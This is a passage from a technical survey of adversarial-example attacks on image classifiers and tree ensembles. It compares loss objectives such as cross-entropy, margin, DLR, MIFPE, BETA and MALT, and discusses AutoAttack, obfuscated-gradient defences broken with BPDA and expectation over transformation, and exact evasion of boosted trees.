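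FAB then projects both the current image and the original image onto the estimated boundary and moves to a point between the two projections, which keeps the search close to the original. When the label changes, FAB moves 10% of the way back towards the original and continues from there. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* states that adding a constant to the scores doesn't change the result either. Unlike DLR, FAB isn't invariant to scaling factors that vary with the image, because they change the linear approximations.

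Xu and colleagues removed the scale inside the network. The last layer computes each score as a weighted sum of features, which depends on the lengths of the feature and weight vectors and on the angle between them. Their attack keeps only the cosine of the angle, multiplies it by 15 and puts the result into the cross-entropy loss. In their 20-step test on seven networks, it lowered robust accuracy by 0.2 to 1.2 points more than the margin loss did.

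But the cosine leaves out the lengths and the offsets, so the class with the largest cosine may not have the largest score. This objective can therefore favour an image that the classifier still labels correctly. The margin was the stronger objective on several networks that Xu and colleagues had trained with their own cosine term. One of these networks still classified 54.77% of images correctly after the cosine attack and 53.56% after the margin attack.

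### Scores that are too small

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training, or GAIRAT, gives more weight to training images close to the decision boundary. It estimates closeness by counting the steps that projected gradient descent takes to change the label. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* tests an attack that multiplies the scores by 10 before the softmax. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for 20-step attacks with a budget of 0.031. The figures for the original scores come from the papers that proposed the defences.

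| Training method | Original scores | Scores multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

Multiplying the scores made the attack weaker on the first two networks but almost 10 points stronger on GAIRAT, whose accuracy fell from the highest of the three to below the standard method's 46.73%. Using more steps had not revealed this weakness, since a 200-step attack with very small steps barely reduced GAIRAT's accuracy.

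The evaluation attributes this to the recovery of a vanished gradient and cites Croce and Hein's experiment. But Croce and Hein divided the scores, and multiplying them instead makes underflow worse.

A better explanation is that cross-entropy weights the wrong classes in proportion to their probabilities. In the two-pixel example, class B gets 55% of that weight with the original scores, 88% when they are multiplied by 10, and only slightly over 50% when they are divided by 10. In a ten-class network with very small scores, each wrong class gets about a ninth of the weight, however close its boundary is. The attack then tries to raise all nine wrong scores at once, although raising one would be enough. GAIRAT's scores were probably small enough to cause this, but the evaluation doesn't give their size. It also didn't include the margin or DLR, which would have shown whether an objective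 that follows a single wrong class does as well.

### Rescaling cross-entropy at every step

Yu and Xu proposed an objective that adjusts the scale automatically for each image and at each step. They called it MIFPE, for "minimising the impact of floating-point errors":

$$L_{\text{MIFPE}}(z, y) = \text{CE}\left(\frac{T z}{\Delta},\, y\right), \qquad \Delta = z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_2}$$

CE is the usual cross-entropy loss, and $T$ is about 1. After the division, the gap between the top two scores is always $T$. For the two-pixel image, $\Delta$ is 1.2 and the rescaled scores are (2.5, 1.5, 1.33). If the original scores are 100 times larger, $\Delta$ is 120 and the rescaled scores are the same. With $T = 1$, the wrong classes together have a probability of at least 0.27 while the label is correct, so the gradient can't vanish through saturation.

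The program must treat $\Delta$ as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the rescaled gap between the top two scores would be constant, and the attack could raise the loss only by bringing the third class closer relative to the second. In the two-pixel example, that would brighten the first pixel and darken the second, moving the image away from the boundary.

Yu and Xu tested the objective with 100 steps, momentum and a steadily decreasing step size. The next table shows robust accuracy for five CIFAR-10 networks. The last column gives the lowest robust accuracy on RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust networks, which comes from a combination of attacks with at least 4,900 iterations.

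| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.06% | 39.77% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 53.85% | 53.74% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.22% | 53.08% |
| Robustness library | 51.56% | 52.07% | 52.81% | 49.84% | 49.25% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.21% |

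MIFPE was the strongest of the four objectives on all five networks and came within 0.7 points of the benchmark figure on each. Yu and Xu attribute this to smaller rounding errors. Rounding clearly ruins cross-entropy on the first network, where the gaps run into the thousands, but the plain margin matches MIFPE there to within one image in 10,000.

Rounding is a poor explanation for the second and third networks. The gaps between the top two scores are below 1 for hypersphere embedding and below 10 for TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, so underflow affects neither network. Yu and Xu also repeated the attack on TRADES in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. If rounding had caused the attack's weakness, 64-bit arithmetic should have removed most of it, but the measured robustness hardly changed. They acknowledge that floating-point error isn't the only reason gradient attacks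 fail.

MIFPE also changes the direction of the gradient in exact arithmetic. When the two-pixel image has moved to (0.82, 0.78), its scores are (2.46, 2.34, 1.6). Ordinary cross-entropy gives B about twice the weight of C, while MIFPE divides the scores by 0.12 and gives B nearly 480 times the weight. So MIFPE spreads its weight over several classes when the image is far from the boundary and concentrates it on the runner-up when the image is close, which seems a sensible strategy for an attack.

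This also fits an observation that Yu and Xu attribute to rounding. On images where cross-entropy failed and MIFPE succeeded, cross-entropy quickly brought the margin close to zero but never below it. They also found that attacks with a fixed $T$ worked best near $T = 1$, where rounding errors were smallest. But $T$ also controls how the attack divides its weight among the classes, so that experiment can't separate the two explanations. Even in exact arithmetic, cross-entropy can mislead an attack, because the loss can rise without the label changing.

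Yu and Xu also argued that the margin and DLR lose strength by discarding most of the scores. They tested this by multiplying the scores so that underflow removed the lowest-scoring classes from the cross-entropy gradient. The attack on TRADES grew stronger as more classes were included, but multiplying the scores also made the softmax more saturated in the versions with fewer classes.

Yu and colleagues extended the method in 2025. They argued that a fixed $T = 1$ has no theoretical basis, and replaced it with a value $t^*$ that the program recalculates before each step. While an untargeted attack is still unsuccessful, $t^*$ is the value of $t$ that maximises $c\,(1 - p_{\pi_1})$, where $c = t/\Delta$ multiplies the scores and $p_{\pi_1}$ is the largest probability after the multiplication. They give the solution as

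$$t^* = \frac{\Delta\, B(B-1)}{-S}, \qquad B = \sum_j e^{c(z_j - z_{\pi_1})}, \qquad S = \sum_j (z_j - z_{\pi_1})\, e^{c(z_j - z_{\pi_1})}$$

$B$ and $S$ depend on $c$, which depends on $t$, so we solve this equation numerically. For the two-pixel image, $t^*$ is about 1.36.

The derivation assumes that the worst rounding error has a fixed absolute size, so a larger gradient would always have a smaller relative error. But floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits, so multiplying a gradient by $c$ doesn't make it more precise. The subtraction $1 - p_{\pi_1}$ does introduce an error of roughly fixed size, but reducing that error requires a smaller $c$, not the $c$ that maximizes the product.

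The new version, T-MIFPE, improved only very slightly on MIFPE. On the level-set network it reached 40.12%, against 40.15% for MIFPE under the same conditions, and on TRADES both reached 53.27%. On two ImageNet networks it was slightly weaker than MIFPE. Yu and colleagues write that T-MIFPE also beats GAMA-PGD, another 100-step attack, on every network, but in their results GAMA-PGD is ahead on the same two ImageNet networks and on two trained on CIFAR-100.

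### Why AutoAttack combines several attacks

On a CIFAR-10 network trained with the MMA method of Ding and colleagues, T-MIFPE left a robust accuracy of 47.05%, the lowest of the six single attacks in the comparison. AutoAttack, the combination that Croce and Hein introduced along with DLR, left 39.76%. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

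- Auto-PGD on untargeted cross-entropy, with 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on targeted DLR, with 100 steps for each of nine target classes.
- A targeted version of FAB, also with nine targets.
- Square Attack, which needs only score-based access. It tries random changes, with a limit of 5,000 queries, and uses no gradients.

Croce and Hein gave two reasons for combining the four attacks. Some networks resist one attack almost completely but are vulnerable to another, and two attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images. They measured the first effect on 49 networks. On the network where it did worst, the cross-entropy attack gave a robust accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the strongest of the four attacks did. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for targeted DLR.

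Targeting accounts for part of that reliability. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted DLR beat the untargeted version on 35 of 36 networks, in one case by more than 12 points. The comparison somewhat favoured the targeted version, which ran once for each of nine target classes, while the untargeted version had five random starts.

Cross-entropy stayed in the combination despite its failures because it did best against randomised defences, which may give the same image different labels on different runs. An image just across the decision boundary can easily get its correct label back on the next run. Maximising cross-entropy keeps lowering the correct class's probability after the label has changed, so the resulting adversarial examples are less likely to revert.

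AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of the 49 networks. The difference exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. For the remaining network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

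In 2025 Yu and colleagues still called AutoAttack the de facto standard for measuring robustness, and used its RobustBench figures as their reference. They criticised how much computation it needs, and cited work in which combinations of attacks like this still overestimated the robustness of ensembles (defences that use several networks together).

A better loss can also lower the robust accuracy that AutoAttack reports. When Yu and Xu replaced AutoAttack's original losses with MIFPE, the robust accuracy of one network fell from 40.22% to 39.89%. Their table's caption calls this network TRADES, but the numbers match the level-set network, whose scores Croce and Hein had divided by 1,000.

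## When the loss rises and the label stays the same

Most of the cross-entropy failures so far came from the scale of the scores. Another weakness would remain even with exact arithmetic and an optimiser that always found the highest loss within the budget, because the model may still classify the image with the highest loss correctly.

Robey and colleagues illustrate this with two lists of class probabilities. With ten classes, the first of which is correct, the lists could be:

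| Probabilities | Cross-entropy | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (0.11, 0.09, 0.1, ..., 0.1) | 2.21 | correct |
| (0.49, 0.51, 0, ..., 0) | 0.71 | wrong |

An attacker choosing between the two lists to maximize cross-entropy would pick the first, and the label wouldn't change. Cross-entropy depends only on the total probability of the wrong classes, which is 89% in the first list. The label changes only if one wrong class overtakes the correct one, which has 11% in that list, and no wrong class there has more than 10%.

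*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) calculates how far the range of losses for correct labels overlaps the range for wrong ones. If the label is correct, the correct class has a probability above $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, so the loss is below $\log K$. If another class has at least as high a score, the correct class has a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss is at least $\log 2$. With ten classes, a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 can therefore occur with either a correct or a wrong label. With two classes, both bounds equal $\log 2$, so the ranges overlap only when there are at least three classes.

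The soft margin from the two-pixel example is at least the largest wrong score minus the correct one, and exceeds that difference by at most $\log(K-1)$. Suppose a wrong class leads the correct one by more than $\log(K-1)$ on some permitted image. The image with the highest cross-entropy has at least as large a soft margin, so a wrong class must lead there too. Exact maximisation of cross-entropy can therefore fail only if no wrong class can lead by more than about 2.2 with ten classes, or 6.9 with a thousand. A lead of 2.2 is negligible in a network whose scores differ by hundreds, but not in one whose scores differ by two or three.

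### A counterexample with three classes

Two lists of probabilities don't show that a classifier could produce both within one budget. Robey and colleagues therefore constructed a complete attack problem, which Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, his doctoral thesis, repeats. The classifier is linear, with two inputs that can take any value, and its scores are

$$z_1 = -x_2 \qquad z_2 = -x_1 \qquad z_3 = x_1$$

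The attacker starts at $(0, -1)$ with an $L_2$ budget of 0.8. The scores there are (1, 0, 0), and class 1 is correct.

Increasing $x_2$ lowers the correct score. Changing $x_1$ raises one wrong score and lowers the other by the same amount, so the changes in the wrong scores cancel in the cross-entropy gradient, which is (0, 0.42). An attacker who follows this gradient reaches $(0, -0.2)$, where the scores are (0.2, 0, 0) and the label is still correct.

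That point has the highest cross-entropy anywhere in the budget. If the attacker moves sideways by $a$ and uses the rest of the budget to increase $x_2$, the soft margin is

$$s(a) = \log(e^{a} + e^{-a}) - 1 + \sqrt{0.64 - a^2}, \qquad s'(a) = \tanh a - \frac{a}{\sqrt{0.64 - a^2}}$$

For positive $a$, $\tanh a$ is less than $a$, while the fraction is greater than $a$ because the square root is below 1. The derivative is therefore negative, and by symmetry any sideways movement lowers the loss.

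The budget still contains adversarial examples. Increasing both inputs by 0.57 gives $(0.57, -0.43)$, with scores of (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) and the label 3. The cross-entropy there is 0.92, lower than the 0.97 at the correctly labelled point $(0, -0.2)$. The boundary is 0.71 from the start, but moving in the cross-entropy direction doesn't reach it until a distance of 1. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy exactly would fail with any budget between 0.71 and 1.

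Doubling all three scores changes no labels, but it moves the maximum of the cross-entropy to about $(0.48, -0.36)$ and its mirror image, where the labels are wrong. The gradient at the starting point still has no sideways component, so the attacker would need a random start to find either point.

### A separate search for every wrong class

Robey and colleagues fix this problem with an attack called BETA ("best targeted attack"). It runs a separate search for each wrong class $j$, maximising $z_j - z_y$, and keeps the image with the largest difference. In the counterexample, the gradient of $z_3 - z_1$ is (1, 1), and following it leads directly to the adversarial example at $(0.57, -0.43)$.

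If every search finds its exact maximum, BETA finds a label change whenever one exists. To prove this, suppose a permitted image $x'$ has a wrong label $j$, with $z_j(x') > z_y(x')$. Let $x_j$ be the permitted image that maximises $z_j - z_y$. Then

$$z_j(x_j) - z_y(x_j) \geq z_j(x') - z_y(x') > 0$$

The correct class therefore doesn't have the highest score at $x_j$, so the label there is wrong, though it might be a third class instead of $j$. The image that BETA keeps has a difference at least as large as this one, so its label is wrong too. The published proof omits the case where the largest difference is zero and the label depends on how the classifier breaks ties.

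The same argument doesn't work for cross-entropy. The image with the highest loss has at least as high a loss as $x'$, but that guarantees only that its loss is at least $\log 2$, and a correctly labelled image can also have a loss that high.

The proof uses only the sign of $z_j - z_y$, so it also covers AutoAttack's targeted DLR objective, provided the attacker tries every wrong class. It covers the untargeted margin too, because maximising over classes and images gives the same result in either order. Searching for each class separately is useful because real optimisers are not exact. The gradient of each difference $z_j - z_y$ doesn't jump when the runner-up changes, and a search for one class can't switch to another partway through. Any of these searches can still stop at a local maximum.

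Each step requires a gradient for every wrong class. Thirty steps take 270 gradients per image on CIFAR-10 and almost 30,000 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Robey and colleagues ran the 30-step attack on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench. The networks' robust accuracy was between 0.03 and 0.17 points higher under this attack than under AutoAttack, and the attack ran about five times faster on average.

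AutoAttack's targeted DLR component, run for 30 steps, matched BETA on one network and was stronger on the other eight by at most 0.13 points. This result supports using score differences with many targets, but doesn't show that BETA's particular objective or optimiser is better.

### Choosing which classes to target

AutoAttack limits computation by targeting only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet 990 others are left out. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, point out that a high-scoring class may not be the easiest to reach. MALT instead ranks classes by estimated distance, which is the gap between two scores divided by the length of the gap's gradient. The fast adaptive boundary attack uses the same estimate for $L_2$ budgets.

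In the two-pixel classifier, class C has the second-highest score at (1, 0.4), but the attacker can't make it the label. MALT would target B first because B's ratio is 0.42, lower than C's 0.72.

Melamed and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier, the class with the smallest ratio is the nearest in the $L_2$ norm. Their printed formula omits the absolute value, and without it the most distant class would have the smallest ratio. Their experiments use $L_\infty$ budgets, for which the denominator should instead be the sum of the absolute gradient entries.

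The fast adaptive boundary attack recalculates its estimates at every step, but MALT calculates the ratio once, at the original image, for the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes. It then runs Auto-PGD with the DLR loss for 100 steps against each of the nine classes with the smallest ratios. This takes up to 1,900 forward and backward passes, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack.

A single estimate is reliable only if the gradients change little between the image and its adversarial examples. Melamed and colleagues measured this change on robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks. The gradients barely changed in random directions but did so more in adversarial ones, so the ranking is an approximation in the directions where the attack relies on it.

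Melamed and colleagues compared MALT with AutoAttack on four CIFAR-100 and five ImageNet networks. MALT succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, and was about five times faster on ImageNet and three and a half times faster on CIFAR-100. It fooled the networks on slightly more images, by at most 0.07 percentage points. On ImageNet, the difference was one to three of the 5,000 images per network. In two of the examples they show, the classes that MALT successfully targeted ranked 18th and 52nd by score, so AutoAttack had never targeted them.

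When MALT calculated the ratio for all the classes instead of 100, the robust accuracy of one ImageNet network stayed at 59.84%. MALT still attacks only nine classes, and an adversarial example may exist only for a class that it skips, so it does not have BETA's guarantee even with exact optimisation.

### The class-centre defence

A defence can also compute its scores in a way that makes the standard objective a poor choice. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences and described how they found each attack. For one of these defences, Pang and colleagues had trained a network to place the features of each image near a fixed centre for its class. If $g(x)$ is the list of features and $\mu_i$ is the centre of class $i$, the scores are

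$$z_i(x) = -\|g(x) - \mu_i\|_2$$

The network labels an input with the class whose centre is nearest. Pang and colleagues tested it with standard attacks such as projected gradient descent, which maximised the softmax cross-entropy of its class scores.

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that objective from the start, because the defence had replaced cross-entropy in training. They found that the largest score was usually near 0 and the others near −200. This reminded them of defensive distillation, so they tried the same repair, dividing the scores by a large constant. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 24% to 18%. They were worried that a constant made any difference, and concluded that the attack needed an objective that better reflected how the classifier worked.

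Their new attack dropped the softmax and minimised the squared distance to the centre of a chosen target class $t$:

$$L(x') = \|g(x') - \mu_t\|_2^2$$

They repeated the attack for each target class. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031, robust accuracy fell below 0.5%.

Dividing the scores by a large constant fixes the rounding, which can explain why it helped, but the attack still failed on 18% of images. A likely reason is that the division also worsens the mismatch between the loss and the label, through the cancellation seen in the three-class counterexample. The wrong classes all had scores near −200, so after the division cross-entropy would pull the features towards nine centres at once, much as it probably did with GAIRAT's small scores.

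Tramèr and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Their final attack removed the softmax, chose a target and made several attempts per image, so its result doesn't show how much each change contributed. Croce and Hein tested a network that Pang and colleagues seem to have trained with the same method. The untargeted margin was just as effective there, so concentrating on one wrong class may be enough.

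The new objective has no guarantee like BETA's, because it ignores the distance to the correct centre. It prefers features at a distance of 9 from the target's centre and 8 from the correct one to features at distances of 10 and 11, although only the second set changes the label. It succeeded because the attack could bring the features close enough to the target's centre. An attacker who wanted the guarantee could maximise the difference between the squared distances instead:

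$$\|g - \mu_y\|^2 - \|g - \mu_t\|^2 = 2\,g \cdot (\mu_t - \mu_y) + \|\mu_y\|^2 - \|\mu_t\|^2$$

This is positive exactly when the target's centre is nearer than the correct one, and it is linear in the features.

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss inconsistent if an attack can fail even when an optimiser finds the loss's true optimum. They identified this problem in their analyses of five of the thirteen defences. For this defence, they instead blamed the difficulty of optimising cross-entropy when the scores are far apart. That explanation fits the attack at the original scale, where rounding was the main obstacle.

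### Cross-entropy in training

Cross-entropy combines all the wrong scores. This makes it smooth, so its gradient doesn't jump when the runner-up changes, as the margin's does, but it also lets the loss rise while the label stays the same. Defenders can reply that cross-entropy still works well enough for adversarial training. Robey and colleagues propose a smoothed training method that avoids the mismatch between loss and label. It searches separately for each wrong class and smooths only the weights that the resulting images receive in the training loss.

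They also argue that training against a cross-entropy attack doesn't guarantee any improvement in robustness, because the attack may miss adversarial examples. This is too pessimistic if the attack finds the exact maximum. Cross-entropy divided by $\log 2$ is at least 1 at every misclassified image, so its maximum is at least 1 for every image that has an adversarial example. The average of this maximum over the data is therefore an upper bound on the share of images that an attacker can get misclassified, and training can lower that bound. Training on the images that an exact BETA attack finds gives a bound at least as tight, because their cross-entropy can't exceed the maximum. Each bound becomes useless once its average cross-entropy exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, since the bound is then above 100%.

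Lowering a bound also doesn't necessarily produce the most robust classifier. Le and colleagues prove that a loss always ranks classifiers by robust error only if it is a multiple of the 0-1 loss plus a constant for each class. Cross-entropy, the margin and DLR don't have this form because they vary among correctly labelled images. The margin identifies a label change for a single image, but its average over many images can rank two classifiers wrongly, because a very large margin on one image can outweigh a mistake on another.

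Le and colleagues found such a reversal among trained CIFAR-10 networks. They compared one network with eight others and pointed out one of the eight that had both higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy. They also found individual images on which the network with the lower cross-entropy was wrong and the other network was right, even under attack. They chose these images to illustrate reversals, so the examples don't show how often reversals happen. They conclude that an attack should use a surrogate loss to search for images and the classification error to decide which of them count.

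The training problem remains even with two classes, where the attacker's mismatch disappears. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) states that no convex loss is adversarially consistent, so for some data, minimizing the adversarial loss needn't minimize the adversarial error. Let $\phi(\alpha)$ be the loss when the correct class leads by $\alpha$. The condition for consistency is that the average of $\phi(\alpha)$ and $\phi(-\alpha)$ is below $\phi(0)$ for some $\alpha$. This never happens for a convex loss such as two-class cross-entropy, $\log(1 + e^{-\alpha})$.

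In practice, using cross-entropy appears to have only a modest downside. Robey and colleagues trained the same network design on CIFAR-10 with several methods and tested each network with five attacks. The next table gives each network's lowest accuracy across the five attacks, because the attack that was usually stronger sometimes left accuracy higher. MART, like TRADES, is a variant of adversarial training. The best checkpoint is the version of the network that did best on separate validation images during training.

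| Training method | Attack steps in training | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy attack | 10 | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES | 10 | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART | 10 | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| BETA | 10 | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA | 20 | 45.27% | 45.25% |

At the best checkpoint, 10-step BETA training was only 0.7 points better than training with a cross-entropy attack, and slightly worse than MART. BETA also takes much more computation, because each step needs a gradient for every wrong class. A developer who saves the best checkpoint therefore has little reason to switch to it.

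The difference is much larger at the last checkpoint. Training with the cross-entropy attack lost more than 4 points after its peak, a decline known as robust overfitting, while BETA training lost almost nothing. Robey and colleagues attribute the decline to the mismatch between cross-entropy and classification error. But BETA training also used several searches per image, and they didn't test a cross-entropy attack that targeted each wrong class in turn, so the extra searches could account for some or all of the improvement.

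## Classifiers whose scores have no useful gradient

Every attack objective so far relies on the chain rule. The program works out how the objective changes with each score, and multiplies that by how the score changes with each pixel:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j}$$

Softmax saturation shrinks the first factor, the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores, but an attacker can avoid this by choosing another function of the scores. If the second factor, the derivative of the scores with respect to the pixels, is zero, every function of the scores has a zero gradient. A defender can make the second factor zero by rounding the pixels before the first layer.

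### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design, and they distinguish three kinds:

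- **Shattered gradients** don't exist or are wrong, because the defence contains a step such as rounding or a numerically unstable calculation.
- **Stochastic gradients** vary from run to run, because the defence changes the network or the input at random.
- **Vanishing and exploding gradients** come from very long calculations, such as a loop that feeds a network's output back into it many times.

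Seven of the nine defences relied on one of these effects. The attacks broke six of them completely and one partially.

| Defence | Problem with the gradient | Dataset | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, sometimes also random | ImageNet | 0% |
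| Stochastic activation pruning | Random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The budgets differ between rows, so the table doesn't rank the defences. The second row also fits the table poorly, because its attack didn't need to repair a gradient. Local intrinsic dimensionality, a method for detecting adversarial examples, missed high-confidence ones that the attacker had made on the original classifier without taking the detector into account.

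To attack a model with shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues run the true model forwards, but replace the step that shatters the gradient with a similar differentiable function when they compute the gradient. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. When a defence $g$ only cleans up the image, so that $g(x) \approx x$, the simplest replacement is the identity function, whose derivative is 1.

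### A rounded image by hand

Suppose the two-pixel classifier rounds each pixel to one decimal place before computing its scores. The image (1, 0.6) still has scores of (3, 1.8, 1.6) and the label A. Moving either pixel by 0.01 no longer changes the scores, because the rounded image stays the same. The derivative of rounding is zero except at the jumps, so the gradient of every objective is zero.

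An attacker who treats rounding as the identity on the backward pass gets the old gradient of $z_B - z_A$, which is (−3, 3). The next table shows sign steps of 0.04, with ties again going to A.

| Step | Image | Rounded image | $z_B - z_A$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 0.60) | (1.0, 0.6) | −1.2 | A |
| 1 | (0.96, 0.64) | (1.0, 0.6) | −1.2 | A |
| 2 | (0.92, 0.68) | (0.9, 0.7) | −0.6 | A |
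| 3 | (0.88, 0.72) | (0.9, 0.7) | −0.6 | A |
| 4 | (0.84, 0.76) | (0.8, 0.8) | 0 | A |
| 5 | (0.80, 0.80) | (0.8, 0.8) | 0 | A |
| 6 | (0.76, 0.84) | (0.8, 0.8) | 0 | A |
| 7 | (0.72, 0.88) | (0.7, 0.9) | 0.6 | B |

The attacker has to keep the unrounded image between steps. If the attacker added 0.04 to the rounded image instead, the next rounding would remove it.

Keeping the real rounding on the forward pass also matters. If the attacker replaced rounding with the identity on both passes, the attack would stop a step too early, at (0.76, 0.84), where the unrounded classifier returns B. The real classifier rounds that image to (0.8, 0.8) and returns A. Athalye and colleagues likewise found that, against real defences, using the replacement on both passes was either much less effective or completely ineffective.

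Rounding moves the boundary a little. This image now needs a change of 0.25 per pixel instead of 0.2, but the mirror image (0.6, 1), whose correct label is B, needs only just over 0.15 because ties go to A. Both images can still be misclassified, although a zero gradient suggests complete robustness.

The input transformations in the study included rounding of this kind, known as bit-depth reduction, and JPEG compression. Athalye and colleagues attacked both using the identity function as the replacement. The inventors of these defences had reported accuracies above 60% for the strongest transformations, and the new attacks reduced those accuracies to 0%.

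Thermometer encoding needs a different replacement. It turns each pixel value into a list of bits that record whether the value exceeds each threshold, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced each threshold with a ramp. (Their formula recovers the encoding by rounding the ramp down, but it should round up.) The defence's inventors had combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under their own attack. The ramp attack reduced this to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training alone. The network had trained against a weak attack, so it hadn't learned to resist a stronger one.

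The original evaluation of thermometer encoding already contained a clue. Adversarial examples made on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, although the white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker with full access should never do worse than one without it. Athalye and colleagues list other symptoms of masking:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
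- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.
- Accuracy stays above zero even with an unlimited budget, which would allow the attacker to replace the image altogether.

Label-only attacks provide another check, because they don't use the gradient.

### Decision trees

Some classifiers have piecewise constant scores even when no defence has been added. A decision tree applies a series of tests such as "is $x_1$ below 1?" and returns the number stored at the leaf it reaches. Boosted trees and random forests add up the numbers from many trees. With two classes, the sign of the total $f(x)$ determines the label.

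*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) illustrates its attack with a single small tree. The tree's score is −2 when $x_1 < 1$, 1 when $1 \leq x_1 < 2$, and 2 when $x_1 \geq 2$ and $x_2 \geq 1$. A fourth leaf covers the remaining inputs. At (0, 3) the score is −2, and small changes to either feature don't change it. The nearest input with a positive score is (1, 3), but the gradient at (0, 3) is zero, so it gives no direction towards that input.

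The attacker can find this input by checking combinations of leaves, but the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of trees. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that deciding whether any input gives an ensemble a positive score is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Their proof turns each clause of a logical formula into a tree. The tree adds 1 to the score if its clause is true and subtracts the total number of clauses if it is false, so the score is positive only if every clause is true.

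The exact attack on a tree ensemble uses a mixed-integer solver, a program for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each threshold question has a variable that records its answer, and each leaf has a variable that records whether the input reaches it. Constraints keep the answers consistent (a value below 1 is also below 2), select one leaf per tree and require the total score to change sign. The solver finds the smallest change to the input that satisfies these constraints.

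A faster attack repeatedly changes whichever single feature raises the score most. To find that feature, it goes through each tree once and skips any branch that would require changing two or more features. The attack still needs scores, but it compares them across finite changes instead of differentiating them. In an ensemble of 1,000 trees, one change may affect only a few leaves, so the total score can rise long before the label changes.

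Kantchelian and colleagues tested seven kinds of classifier on distinguishing handwritten 2s from 6s. Boosted trees and random forests, which have no gradient, had error rates of only 0.25% and 0.20%, but they were the easiest to fool under all four measures of distance. The comparison with the neural network is slightly biased against the trees, because a solver found the smallest possible changes that fooled them, while gradient descent gave only an upper limit on the smallest change for the network. But the solver also found the smallest changes for the linear classifiers, and the trees were still easier to fool.

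Training boosted trees against the fast attack made them much harder to fool by changing a few pixels, but easier to fool under the other three distance measures. In *Treant*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) included a formal model of the attacker in the loss that guides each step in building a tree. They report that the resulting ensembles were accurate and nearly insensitive to evasion attacks on three datasets.

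### Averaging over randomness

When a classifier is random, the gradient from a single run may point in an unhelpful direction. Athalye and colleagues average over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation. If $t$ is a random transformation of the image and $f$ is the classifier's output, they use

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_t\, \nabla_x f(t(x))$$

and estimate the right-hand side from a sample. For stochastic activation pruning, which switches off neurons at random, ten runs per step were enough. With a budget of 0.031, accuracy fell to 0%. The inventors of random resizing and padding had attacked a small fixed set of patterns, which left an accuracy of 32.8%, and dismissed a larger set as computationally impossible. Averaging over fresh random patterns reduced accuracy to 0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if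 the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

*Comment on "Adv-BNN"* (2019) describes the same weakness in an evaluation of a randomised network. Averaging the gradients lowered the network's measured accuracy. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network with a random last layer. Its accuracy under attack was 48.0% with one run per gradient, 45.0% with five and 43.9% with ten.

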